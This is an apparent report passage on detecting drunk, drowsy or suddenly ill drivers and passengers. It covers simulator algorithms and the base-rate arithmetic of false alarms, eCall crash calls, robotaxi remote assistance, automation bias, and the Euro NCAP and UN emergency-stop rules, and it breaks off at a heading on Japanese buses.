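A car can record how alcohol and tiredness change a person's driving. In earlier simulator work, algorithms using driving data alone detected drivers at or above the legal alcohol limit about as well as the roadside sobriety test used by US police, according to the Western Transportation Institute (2016). Average speed and variation in lane position were the most precise signs of intoxication.

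The most detailed figures come from Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, which reissues a 2022 report with its technical content unchanged. They used data from a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. Their algorithm combined the outputs of a group of decision trees to classify each stretch of driving as impaired or not, then used a second statistical model to smooth the results over time. For alcohol, they compared the algorithm's output with the driver's known blood alcohol level. For drowsiness, they used video to identify episodes in which a sleepy driver had left the lane.

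They then ran each algorithm again after adjusting for how each person normally drives. For a signal s, such as the size of steering corrections, they calculated

**z = (s − μ) / σ**

where μ is that driver's unimpaired average and σ is how much the signal usually varies. If a driver's corrections average 2 degrees and usually vary by half a degree, corrections of 3 degrees give a z of 2, which is unusual. For someone who averages 3 degrees, they give a z of 0.

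| Condition | Adjusted to the driver's own baseline? | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | No | 3% | 99% |
| Alcohol | Yes | 89% | 59% |
| Drowsiness | No | 17% | 93% |
| Drowsiness | Yes | 92% | 68% |

Without the baseline, the alcohol detector was no better than chance. With it, the detector caught most drunk drivers but also flagged 41% of the sober driving. Both versions had an accuracy of 68%, which doesn't reflect this difference because accuracy counts missed drunk drivers and false alarms as equally bad.

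The need for a baseline is also a weakness. Brown and colleagues had recordings of each driver sober, but a car has to collect its own. It has none for someone who has just borrowed it, and if a driver drinks before most trips, it may treat drunk driving as normal for that person. Brown and colleagues suggest that the car keep updating the baseline except when it detects impairment, but any impaired driving it misses would still be added to the baseline.

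Detecting impairment from driving data is also slow. The alcohol algorithm used five minutes of driving at a time, and NHTSA reported in 2010 that an earlier version needed about eight. Neither could stop a drunk driver from setting off or respond to a driver who has just collapsed. Lane assist also does much of the steering, so the weaving that the algorithm is designed to detect may never appear. NHTSA raised this concern, and the carmakers agreed. The unconscious man on the E314 had lane assist and cruise control on, so his car might have kept its lane better than one steered by a healthy driver.

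### Telling illness from sleep or drink

Brown and colleagues also tested each algorithm on drivers with an impairment it was not designed to detect. When they gave the alcohol detector data from drowsy but sober drivers, the decision trees alone correctly classified 91% of it as sober. After the smoothing step, this fell to 11%, so the finished detector would have classified nearly all of these drivers as drunk. They think further tuning might fix this. Adding head position seems to have fixed it, with results of 99% or more. The report labels these results sensitivity, but they are presumably specificity, since none of the drivers were drunk.

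The drowsiness detector did poorly on the drivers who had been drinking, but the researchers could not say how often it was wrong, because these drivers had driven late at night and some of those it flagged may well have been tired too. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling intoxication from drowsiness "remains a significant challenge".

Sudden illness is harder still to test, because researchers cannot ethically induce heart attacks in volunteers. The closest of Ahsani and Khalaj's 17 behaviours is "Sleep / Eyes Closed". The system would presumably put a driver who has fainted in that class, because it has no label for fainting.

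Breathing and heartbeat might distinguish the two. Radar in the cabin can detect the chest moving with each breath and, more faintly, with each heartbeat. Pressure sensors in the seat can detect the same movements, and electrodes in the steering wheel can record the heart's electrical signal while both hands hold it. But road vibration can be much larger than the movement from a heartbeat, and a slumped driver's hands may have left the wheel when the signal matters most.

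A pulse is also only partial evidence. If the heart stops, a working sensor should show it within seconds, which might have helped the man on the Austrian A14. But many people having a heart attack or a stroke still have a pulse in the normal range, and someone who has fainted may breathe much like someone asleep. Tests on healthy volunteers can therefore show that a sensor counts heartbeats correctly, but not that it recognises an emergency. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) says that most of the technologies in the agency's two 2024 reviews, which also covered physiological sensors, were at an early stage or not designed for use in vehicles.

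A simpler test is for the car to sound a chime and wait for the driver to touch the wheel or brake. A driver who is well will nearly always do so, and one who is dozing will often wake up. The test shows whether the driver can respond, which is most of the information the car needs before stopping. It can't distinguish a faint from a very deep or drunken sleep, a difference that an ambulance dispatcher would want to know.

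### Whether the errors fall evenly

An average error rate can hide a group for whom the system works badly. The carmakers' association warns that breath alcohol relates to blood alcohol differently depending on sex, weight and the time since drinking, and that a camera looking for a flushed face may be sensitive to skin complexion. It also says that age and fitness, among other things, could cause false alarms, and that a system could mistake a disability or chronic health condition for impairment. It gives no measurements. These concerns are physically plausible, although carmakers have an interest in stressing difficulties with equipment they may have to install.

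The training data would also need to cover these differences. Ahsani and Khalaj list variation in sex, age, clothing, glasses and masks among their drivers, but not in skin tone or disability. Even a varied set of images would not be enough, because a regulator would need separate error rates for each group, and people with rare disabilities would have to be recruited deliberately.

A personal baseline might protect some of these drivers, since someone whose eyelids always droop would not look unusual by their own standard. Medication is harder to account for because it can change from week to week. Beta blockers slow the pulse, so a heart sensor that compares a patient with the general population might flag a healthy reading. A sensor that uses the patient's own baseline might flag the first week of treatment. If a sedative makes the driver sleepy, however, a drowsiness alarm is correct.

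The association suggests letting disabled drivers switch the system off where appropriate, and starting with a less strict alcohol threshold, which would flag fewer people wrongly and focus on the heavily drunk. Both changes would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. Offering several kinds of sensor seems better where affordable, because a drooping eyelid does not affect a breath sensor's reading.

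### Errors near the legal limit

According to NHTSA's February 2026 report, no in-vehicle technology in production can passively measure a blood or breath alcohol concentration at or above 0.08 g/dL. NHTSA calls the error rate of detection technology around the legal limit "unacceptably high". The agency also says that it knows of no technology for which anyone claims close to 99.9% accuracy, and that nobody has independently verified such accuracy.

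An alcohol sensor is most likely to misclassify drivers who are close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.08 g/dL and the sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.005 g/dL. A driver at 0.075 is one standard deviation below the limit, so the sensor will put her above it about 16% of the time. It will miss a driver at 0.085 equally often, but it will almost never be wrong about a driver at 0.06. A test that used only sober and very drunk people would therefore make this sensor look nearly perfect.

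How bad a false alarm is depends partly on how much the driver has drunk. In its 2024 report, NHTSA counts it as a false positive when a system flags someone whose impairment is below the legal limit. That includes the woman at 0.075, and many people would mind stopping her less than stopping someone who had drunk nothing. A sober driver who has just used mouthwash may also set off a false alarm. A manufacturer that publishes one false-alarm rate for both kinds of driver gives a regulator too little information.

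### Why 99.9% may not be enough

NHTSA reports that Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, alcohol-impaired driving has a low base rate of about one trip in 1,800.

Now imagine a detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, used once on every trip:

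- It flags 99.9% of the 127 million impaired trips, which is almost 127 million correct alarms. It misses about 127,000.
- It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 226.9 billion trips, which is about 227 million false alarms.
- Of roughly 354 million alarms, 127 million are correct, so only about 36% of flagged drivers are impaired.

The calculation is uncertain because it combines a trip count from a 2022 survey with impaired-driving episodes from 2020, when the pandemic changed how people travelled. The CDC's episodes also may not match trips at or above 0.08 g/dL. If there were five times as many impaired trips as the calculation assumes, about 74% of alarms would be correct.

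NHTSA's estimate of the errors is lower. It says 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of wrong decisions a year, counting both false alarms and missed cases, but doesn't show its calculation. It may have assumed that only some cars would have the technology. If equipped cars made a tenth of all trips, for example, there would be about 23 million errors a year. Ann Carlson, then the agency's acting head, had earlier said in an interview quoted by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, that with nearly a billion trips a day, 99.9% accuracy could mean a million false alarms. If she meant a million a day, that is 365 million a year, much higher than NHTSA's estimate.

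The carmakers' association uses a stricter example, in which one trip in 10,000 produces a false positive. It says in its main text that this could affect "thousands" of unimpaired drivers each day, and The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* repeats that wording. But in a footnote, the association calculates about 110,000 false positives a day, or some 40 million a year, based on 1.1 billion daily trips. NHTSA's count of driving trips works out at about 620 million a day, which would give about 62,000 false positives daily.

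The table applies the same calculation to the carmakers' example and to Brown and colleagues' alcohol detector, using NHTSA's trip figures. The carmakers' example doesn't include a sensitivity, so the table uses an assumed value of 99.9%.

| Detector | Correct alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% sensitivity and specificity | 127 million | 227 million | 36% |
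| One false alarm in 10,000 trips | 127 million | 23 million | 85% |
| Brown and colleagues, with baseline | 113 million | 93 billion | 0.1% |

In the simulator, about half of the alarms from Brown and colleagues' detector were correct, because about a third of the driving was done drunk. Drunk driving is far rarer on ordinary roads, so with the same error rates, only about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

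Assuming that a detector is used once on every trip also makes it look more accurate than it is, because a car that checks its driver continuously has many chances to be wrong. If it made an independent decision every minute with 99.9% specificity, it would raise a false alarm on about 2% of 20-minute trips. A specificity figure therefore means little unless the manufacturer says whether it applies to a frame, a minute or a whole journey.

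Combining sensors can considerably reduce false alarms. Suppose a car acts only when both the 99.9% detector and Brown and colleagues' algorithm flag the driver. Adding the algorithm would remove 59% of the detector's false alarms and 11% of its correct ones, raising the share of alarms that are correct from 36% to about 55%. This holds only if the two make unrelated mistakes. In the car full of drunk friends, a second breath sensor would add little, but steering data might show that the driver is sober.

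Supporters of the technology think it is closer than that. In The Independent's report, Stephanie Manning of Mothers Against Drunk Driving says her group has seen many types of technology that can solve drunk driving, and that the problem is deployment. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working. A detector that is correct for 36% of the people it flags would be a poor basis for immobilising their cars, but might be good enough for a warning. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver was at or above the limit. Even if the 99.9% detector prevented all of them, it would raise about 18,000 false alarms for each life saved.

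### How rare sudden illness is

Collapse at the wheel is much rarer than drunk driving. Investigators for the US National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey attributed about 1.3% of the crashes they examined between 2005 and 2007 to a driver's medical emergency, such as a seizure, a blackout or a diabetic reaction. US police record roughly six million crashes a year, so the same share would be about 80,000. This estimate is rough because the survey left out minor crashes and neither count includes drivers who collapsed without crashing.

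On these numbers, illness causes a crash on about one trip in 2.8 million. A detector with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would flag almost all of the 80,000 ill drivers, but also the same 227 million well ones, so only about one alarm in 2,800 would be genuine. If ten times as many drivers collapsed as the crash figures suggest, about one alarm in 280 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine at the original rate, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in about 2.8 million trips.

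Asking the driver to respond would eliminate most false alarms. Suppose the car sounds a chime after every alarm, and one healthy driver in a thousand fails to respond. False alarms then fall from 227 million to 227,000. Another 80,000 drivers are ill and cannot answer, so about one remaining alarm in four is genuine. The check adds a few seconds' delay and produces 227 million unnecessary chimes, or about one for every thousand trips. Some of the 227,000 drivers will be asleep, and their cars need to stop too, even if most of them don't need an ambulance.

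## Reporting to a human who decides

Most alarms for a rare condition are false, so in a detect-and-report design a human has to sort the real alarms from the false ones. How well that person can do this depends on what the car sends, what they can see and order from a distance, and how long each step takes. Two kinds of system on public roads already work roughly this way. Some cars phone the emergency services after a crash, and driverless taxi companies employ staff who check on passengers remotely.

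### Cars that report a crash

Every new car model approved in the EU since 31 March 2018 must have eCall. When the car's sensors detect a serious collision, usually one that fires the airbags, the car dials the emergency number 112. It sends a short standard message with the time, its position, direction of travel and identification number, and whether a sensor or a person triggered the call. It then opens a voice line, and an operator asks what has happened. If nobody answers, the operator has to decide what to do based on the message and the lack of a reply.

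The European Commission has estimated that eCall cuts emergency response times by 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside. Part of the gain presumably comes from eCall sending the car's location, since people who have just crashed on an unfamiliar road often can't say where they are.

Drivers can also start a call with an SOS button, and some press it by accident or because they want a breakdown truck. Most of these false calls take a minute of the operator's time and don't send out an ambulance, because the driver can explain the mistake. The voice line filters out false alarms much as a chime does for a drowsy driver. But eCall detects crashes, not illness, so it would not have reported the unconscious man on the E314 while his car was still driving along the motorway, unless someone had pressed the button.

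An eCall message also doesn't include an estimate of how badly anyone is hurt. Some American cars transmit enough crash data to calculate one. In 2008, an expert panel convened by the CDC advised treating a calculated risk of severe injury of 20% or more as high and responding urgently. By the threshold rule, 20% is the right level if missing a severe injury is four times as bad as responding urgently to a minor one.

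Kononen, Flannagan and Wang (2011) fitted a model of this kind to US crash records from 1999 to 2008. It estimates the probability that at least one person in the vehicle is severely injured. Its most important inputs are the sudden change in speed, seat belt use and the direction of the impact. At the 20% threshold, it had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 crashes cause severe injuries. The model would flag 80 of these and miss 120. It would also flag 196 of the other 9,800, so about 29% of its alarms would be correct. That is far better than the one in 2,800 for sudden illness, because severe injury is fairly common among crashes. In the 120 missed crashes, an operator is still on the line and can send an ambulance. The miss is dangerous mainly if she takes "low risk" to mean that nobody is hurt.

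Japan's D-Call Net, which began trials in 2015, uses crash data to calculate the probability of death or serious injury, then alerts the fire service and hospitals with a medical helicopter. A doctor can prepare to fly before a crew at the roadside asks for a doctor. The system's own backers estimated that treatment would start about 17 minutes sooner. The doctor gets a probability and decides whether it justifies a flight. This arrangement is sensible, and it is close to what Jeffrey wanted in his polio vaccine example.

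### A nurse at the other end

Silva and Iqbal left open whether a police officer or a clinician should receive a report about a sick or drunk driver. In *A Fair and Ethical Healthcare Artificial Intelligence System for Monitoring Driver Behavior*, Oueida, Hossain and colleagues (2021) propose sending it to a triage nurse in a hospital emergency department, because doctors there are constantly moving between patients. In their design, the car collects readings such as heart rate, software classifies the situation, and the nurse chooses whom to involve. She might ask a social worker to speak to a suicidal driver, or send paramedics to a crash. For a drunk driver, she would call a taxi and a tow truck to take him and his car home.

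The case of the drunk driver is a good argument for having a person decide. Police might respond to the same report with an arrest, which would give drivers a strong reason to disable the system. But a tow truck is only useful once the car has stopped, so the nurse would first have to persuade the driver to pull over. Nobody has tested whether this works. The proposal is only a design, and Oueida and colleagues had not decided how the car would obtain the health readings.

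The car also decides whether to notify the nurse, and it reveals the driver's location only when it judges that his life is in danger. Oueida and colleagues want to limit access to the location so that the police can't use the system for surveillance. The designers would therefore decide in advance how to weigh the driver's privacy against his rescue. A nurse who suspected a stroke could talk to him but couldn't send an ambulance if the software didn't rate his condition as life-threatening.

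### Passengers who do not wake up

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence about reporting in practice. Emergency crews in Austin, Texas, call unresponsive passengers in these taxis "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months of service there. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* attributes the figure to Roger Patterson, a commander in the county's emergency medical service. Austin officials put San Francisco's total of such calls for 2025 at 250. Robotaxi companies publish no figures.

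These calls are rare compared with the number of trips. Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At a million trips a month, 250 calls a year would be one call for every 48,000 trips. The true rate in San Francisco was higher, because the million trips include those in other Californian cities and Waymo made fewer trips earlier in the year.

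When a passenger doesn't respond, a remote assistant speaks through the car's speakers and looks through the cabin camera. If that fails, company rules often require a call to 911. Austin's dispatchers then treat the case as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Patterson says only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital.

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A Waymo assistant tried repeatedly to wake him and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. He was fine, and he told a reporter that the response made him more likely to use Waymo. If his heart had stopped, the same response would have come far too late. A system that calls too soon for the 97% can therefore still call too late for the 3%.

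### Whether a 3% chance justifies the call

At a 3% chance of an emergency, the threshold rule favours calling only if a missed emergency is at least 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, times as bad as a wasted call. A wasted call occupies a crew that, as Patterson points out, somebody else may need, and a trip to hospital doesn't show that the passenger would otherwise have died. The comparison is therefore less one-sided than it looks to the many people who would accept that ratio at once because they are comparing a death with an hour of a crew's time.

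Suppose one wasted call in 1,000 delays an ambulance long enough that someone elsewhere dies. The 97 wasted calls in every hundred would then cause about 0.1 deaths. If the three passengers taken to hospital each had a one in ten chance of dying without the call, calling saves 0.3 lives and is clearly worthwhile. If the chance was only one in a hundred, calling saves 0.03 lives and does more harm than good. Austin can't tell from its figure for hospital trips which case applies. It would need to know what was wrong with the three passengers and what happened to them.

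The 3% is also an average over calls. In 20 of every 100 calls, for example, the assistant might not be able to see the passenger breathing. If two of those 20 passengers need a hospital, and only one of the other 80 does, the chance of an emergency is 10% in the first group and 1.25% in the second. Calling 911 for the first group then makes sense if a missed emergency is at least 9 times as bad as a wasted call, but for the second group it has to be at least 79 times as bad. A city could reduce wasted calls by keeping 911 for the first group and using a cheaper response for the second, such as sending a company employee to knock on the window.

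Companies have little reason to pay for that employee. A wasted call costs Waymo almost nothing, because the city provides the crew, while a dead passenger would cost it a great deal. The company's ratio is therefore much higher than the city's, and its threshold is lower. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made a similar complaint about driverless vehicles in general, telling the reporter that companies lose much of their incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility, and that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the industry. Charging companies for wasted calls would bring the two ratios closer, but too high a charge would make staff slow to report real emergencies.

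### The birth in San Francisco

On 8 December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo taxi on her way to a University of California, San Francisco hospital. According to Transport Topics' *Woman Has Baby in Waymo Self-Driving Taxi in San Francisco*, Waymo's rider support team detected "unusual activity", called the passenger and alerted 911. The taxi arrived at the hospital before emergency services reached her.

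Reporting worked well here, but the case was easy. The passenger was awake and could explain what was happening, and her destination was already a hospital, so nobody had to decide whether to divert the car. The case shows that Waymo can notice some events during a ride, without waiting until a passenger fails to get out. It is unclear whether software or a person noticed first. Waymo credited its support team but declined to explain how it knew, while Transport Topics attributes the detection to the vehicle.

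### Who answers, and what they can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their vehicles. The published replies begin with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks. Waymo's reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, is the most informative for this purpose.

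Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) confirms that the 70 include its Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with crashes, the police and passengers caught up in an incident.

That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles and, with over 400,000 paid trips a week, for about 34 trips an hour. The ratio may be adequate for driving questions, because the assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and often resolves it before anyone answers. When someone does answer, the reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter.

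A welfare check takes much longer than a driving question. An assistant who spends 20 seconds on each driving question could answer 180 in an hour, but could make only four 15-minute welfare checks. The 70 assistants may not be the only people available, since some passengers' calls go to rider support staff, whom Waymo may count separately.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office was particularly concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compares the companies and finds average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It also reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The table gives details for four companies that carry passengers.

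| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | What they can do to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | United States and Philippines | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Advise it. A few can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Advise it, change its path or destination, unlock its doors, drive it at up to 10 mph |
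| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Advise it |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Suggest or approve driving choices |

Delays of this size could matter a lot to someone steering a car remotely, but they make no practical difference to someone deciding whether a passenger needs an ambulance. The extra tenth of a second from Manila is trivial compared with Kasendar's hour.

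What triggers the report matters more. Tesla's staff connect to a car only when its driving software or a rider sends a request for help, and Waymo's remote assistants also respond to requests from the car. Zoox riders can press an emergency button above their heads. An unconscious passenger can't ask for help, so a person will check on him only if the software treats his stillness as a reason to send a request. If the software sends one only after he misses his stop, a passenger who collapses two minutes into a 40-minute ride could travel for 38 minutes before anyone notices.

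Staff also differ in what they can order the car to do. An assistant who can change the destination could in principle send the car to a hospital, and one who can unlock the doors could let a passer-by in to help. Tesla lists both powers, but for keeping trips moving, not for medical emergencies.

### California's 30-second rule

From 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that deploys light driverless vehicles to certify that it has a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, staffed so that someone answers within 30 seconds. That person must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, which rules out a call centre that only takes messages.

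An official near the car must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The 30-second limit covers calls from officials to the company, but not calls from passengers or the time an assistant takes to notice that a passenger has stopped responding. For passengers, the California DMV requires only two-way communication, with no deadline, for use when the vehicle has a failure or another condition that would endanger someone. This wording is mainly about trouble with the vehicle, and lawyers could dispute whether a passenger's heart attack counts. A firefighter who finds a sleeping passenger in a locked taxi can therefore expect the company to answer within 30 seconds, but the passenger may have been lying there for an hour before anyone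 called the firefighter.

### Poor views, lost connections and busy lines

A remote assistant knows only what the equipment shows. Breathing moves the chest by a few millimetres, which a camera in a dark cabin may not pick up under a winter coat. If the assistant can't see breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack, so a poor picture leads directly to an urgent call. A better sensor might help more than a better rule. Road vibration would not interfere with cabin radar in a taxi that has stopped at the end of its trip. If the radar reliably showed that the passenger was breathing, the dispatcher could send one person instead of a full crew.

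Remote assistants also can't touch a passenger. An ordinary taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger by the shoulder and, in most cases, find out within seconds whether anything is wrong. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency because a taxi driver may not know how to respond. That is plausible when a passenger is giving birth, but less so when a passenger has fallen asleep.

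An incident in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows how much remote staff can depend on someone at the scene. A Waymo stopped in the middle of the street and blocked an ambulance heading for a mass shooting, Patterson told council members on 29 April, according to The Austin Chronicle. The City of Austin (2026) had scheduled a briefing on such incidents for that day. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, got into the front seat and, after talking to Waymo's staff for nearly a minute, drove the car into a parking garage. The episode took under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route.

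Losing the connection is more dangerous for the passenger than for the traffic. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with their assistants, and Aurora's trucks would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered a request. But an unconscious passenger would still be in danger after the car had parked, because nobody would know that he needed help. A reporting system needs a second way to send its message, and designers have to decide beforehand what the car should do if that fails too.

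Staff can also have too much to do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The stops come to about 23 for each of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo reported two months later. An average ratio of staff to cars is a poor guide to a night like this, when cars all need help for the same reason. An earthquake would be worse, because staff would have to deal with injured passengers as well as blocked streets. The 30-second rule gives companies a reason to keep spare capacity, at least for calls from officials.

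### When the human only follows a rule

In Austin, it is hard to tell who decides. The remote assistant and the dispatcher both follow rules, so neither has to judge how likely it is that a young man picked up outside a bar at 2 a.m. is just asleep. The first person free to use judgement may be the paramedic who opens the door.

There are good reasons for such rules. After 50 harmless sleepers, an assistant with full discretion might assume that the next one is harmless too, and at a 3% rate she would usually be right. A fixed rule protects the exceptions from that assumption. But it also means that whoever wrote the rule makes the value judgement, just as they would if the car dialled 911 itself. A company that defends such a system by saying that a human decides is misdescribing it. Whether the assistant should carry any blame for the result is a separate moral question.

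### Deference to the alert

People often defer to a machine even when they are free to disagree with it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges, which were always right, in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

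These were students in a laboratory, and a trained clinician might do better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

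Neither experiment involved drivers or taxi passengers, so the percentages won't carry over, but the direction of the effect probably will. A nurse who receives "probable intoxication" with a set of readings is less likely to spot a diabetic emergency than one who sees the readings first. The lack of an alert can mislead her too, because an operator used to automatic alerts may assume all is well when none appears. Designers could show the evidence before the label, or let the operator record her own view before she sees the label. Both take a few extra seconds, which is usually an acceptable delay once the car has stopped.

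A human can also pass a mistake to the machine. In Austin, a Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", according to School Bus Fleet, which cites the US National Transportation Safety Board. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car passed the bus while its stop sign was out. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats the incident as grounds for doubting that this safeguard works. The car sent the question because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. A car that sent a question about whether its passenger was ill would also have little basis for overruling the reply, which would come from someone looking at the same dim image.

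## Letting the vehicle act by itself

A car at 100 km/h travels about 833 m in 30 seconds. If the driver has passed out, even a remote assistant who answers within that time may be too late to prevent a crash. Some cars therefore have an emergency stop system that acts without asking anyone outside the vehicle. When the driver stops responding, the system warns them, switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a halt. Many versions then call for help.

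### From closed eyes to a standstill

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives time limits for most of this sequence. Euro NCAP is a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, and its protocol isn't law. A carmaker that leaves out the emergency stop loses 2 of the 30 points for driver engagement but can still sell the car.

Under the protocol, a driver is in a microsleep when his eyes close for one to two seconds, and asleep after three. The car may classify him as unresponsive once his eyes have been closed for six seconds, or if he ignores a distraction warning for three seconds. It must then immediately warn him with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. If he doesn't respond, the car must start to intervene within five seconds of that warning. It keeps its lane and its distance from the car in front while it slows to a stop, or at least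 to below 10 km/h. The intervention ends if the driver responds.

The table applies these limits to a driver whose eyes close while the vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h. The last row is a calculation that assumes the vehicle brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, starting at the latest permitted moment.

| Time since the eyes closed | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | Microsleep warning | 28 to 56 m |
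| 3 seconds | Sleep warning | 83 m |
| 6 seconds | Driver classified as unresponsive, distinct warning | 167 m |
| 11 seconds | Latest start of the intervention | 306 m |
| 25 seconds | Car at a standstill | 499 m |

A car that followed this timetable would have stopped the unconscious man on the E314 within about half a kilometre.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) checks the function by having a test driver close his eyes for at least 13 seconds and keep them closed until the intervention is over. Alternatively, he stares at his lap for at least 14 seconds. He also wears a randomly chosen accessory that partly hides his face. The laboratory does this once per car. If the car fails and the manufacturer makes a convincing case for a repeat, the car has to pass two more runs at the manufacturer's expense. One successful run shows that the function can work, but is little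 evidence of how often it would fail.

### Which decisions cannot wait

Steering is the most urgent task. Suppose the driver lets go of the wheel when the car's heading is one degree off. At 100 km/h the car drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane in less than two seconds. At that point no system can determine whether the driver is ill, asleep or looking at a phone. The car has to hold its lane whatever the cause, which is acceptable because this hardly harms a driver who is well.

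The decision to slow down can wait a few seconds longer, but not long enough for a remote human to make it. Suppose the car called a station when it classified the driver as unresponsive, and somebody answered 30 seconds later, the limit California sets for calls from emergency officials. If the car held its speed while waiting, it would have travelled a kilometre since the driver's eyes closed. Under Euro NCAP's timetable, it would already have been stationary for about 11 seconds.

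Once the car has stopped somewhere reasonably safe, a human can decide what help to send. The car should call while it is still slowing down, because a person whose heart has stopped needs resuscitation within minutes. An operator may then be on the line soon after the car stops.

The choice of stopping place falls between the two. A car that can hold its lane could drive on slowly for a minute while someone at a station looked for a lay-by on a map, but that person may not be able to steer it there. The Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Automotive Vehicles — Steering Equipment’s — Method of Evaluation* (2024), an Indian standard that draws heavily on the UN's steering rules, does not allow general approval of systems that let signals from outside the vehicle control its steering. This is because of concerns about who would be responsible for the vehicle and the lack of internationally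 agreed protocols for sending the data. In a car approved under such a rule, a police officer at a central station could give advice but could not steer, so the car's own computer would have to steer if the driver were unconscious.

### The UN rule on unresponsive drivers

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment in the countries that apply it, calls the emergency stop a risk mitigation function. *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, defines this as an emergency function that, if the driver becomes unresponsive, can steer the vehicle for a limited time to bring it to a safe stop within a "target stop area". The Indian standard uses the same definition and gives examples of such areas: an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the roadside, the slowest lane, or the lane the car is already in.

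The function entered the regulation partly because the carmakers' representative warned that previously approved safety systems might no longer qualify under the version of the rules then in force (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2021). In the discussions that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the British expert saw benefits but found it unclear how robust the communication between car and driver would be. The Swedish expert was still considering the effect on traffic safety. The Norwegian expert supported the systems but asked the carmakers whether the systems carried risks that regulators should know about.

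GlobalAutoRegs records that seven parties voted for the change, none against, and 27 abstained. Countries abstain for many reasons, so the vote doesn't show that 27 of them doubted the function, nor is it strong evidence that it is safe. The amended rules came into force in January 2022.

Regulators are still working out how to measure when an intervention starts. France raised the matter after a case in market surveillance (checks on vehicles already on sale). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) describes the carmakers' proposal to treat the signal that switches on the hazard lights as the start. That signal may come no earlier than five seconds after the warning. The UN working party adopted an amended version in September 2026, and the final vote is due in March 2027.

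Euro NCAP wants the car to intervene within five seconds of the warning, while the UN proposal would not allow the hazard lights to come on until at least five seconds after it. If both periods start with the same warning, a carmaker has almost no freedom over the timing. It could perhaps have the car take over the steering during the warning and switch on the hazard lights at exactly five seconds.

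A minimum warning time lets a healthy driver cancel, and a maximum stops an unconscious one from travelling too far. At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels another 28 m with nobody in control for each second added to the warning. Engineers who choose five seconds have to weigh the harm of an unnecessary intervention against the harm of a delayed one, as they do when they choose an intervention threshold.

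### Buttons on Japanese buses

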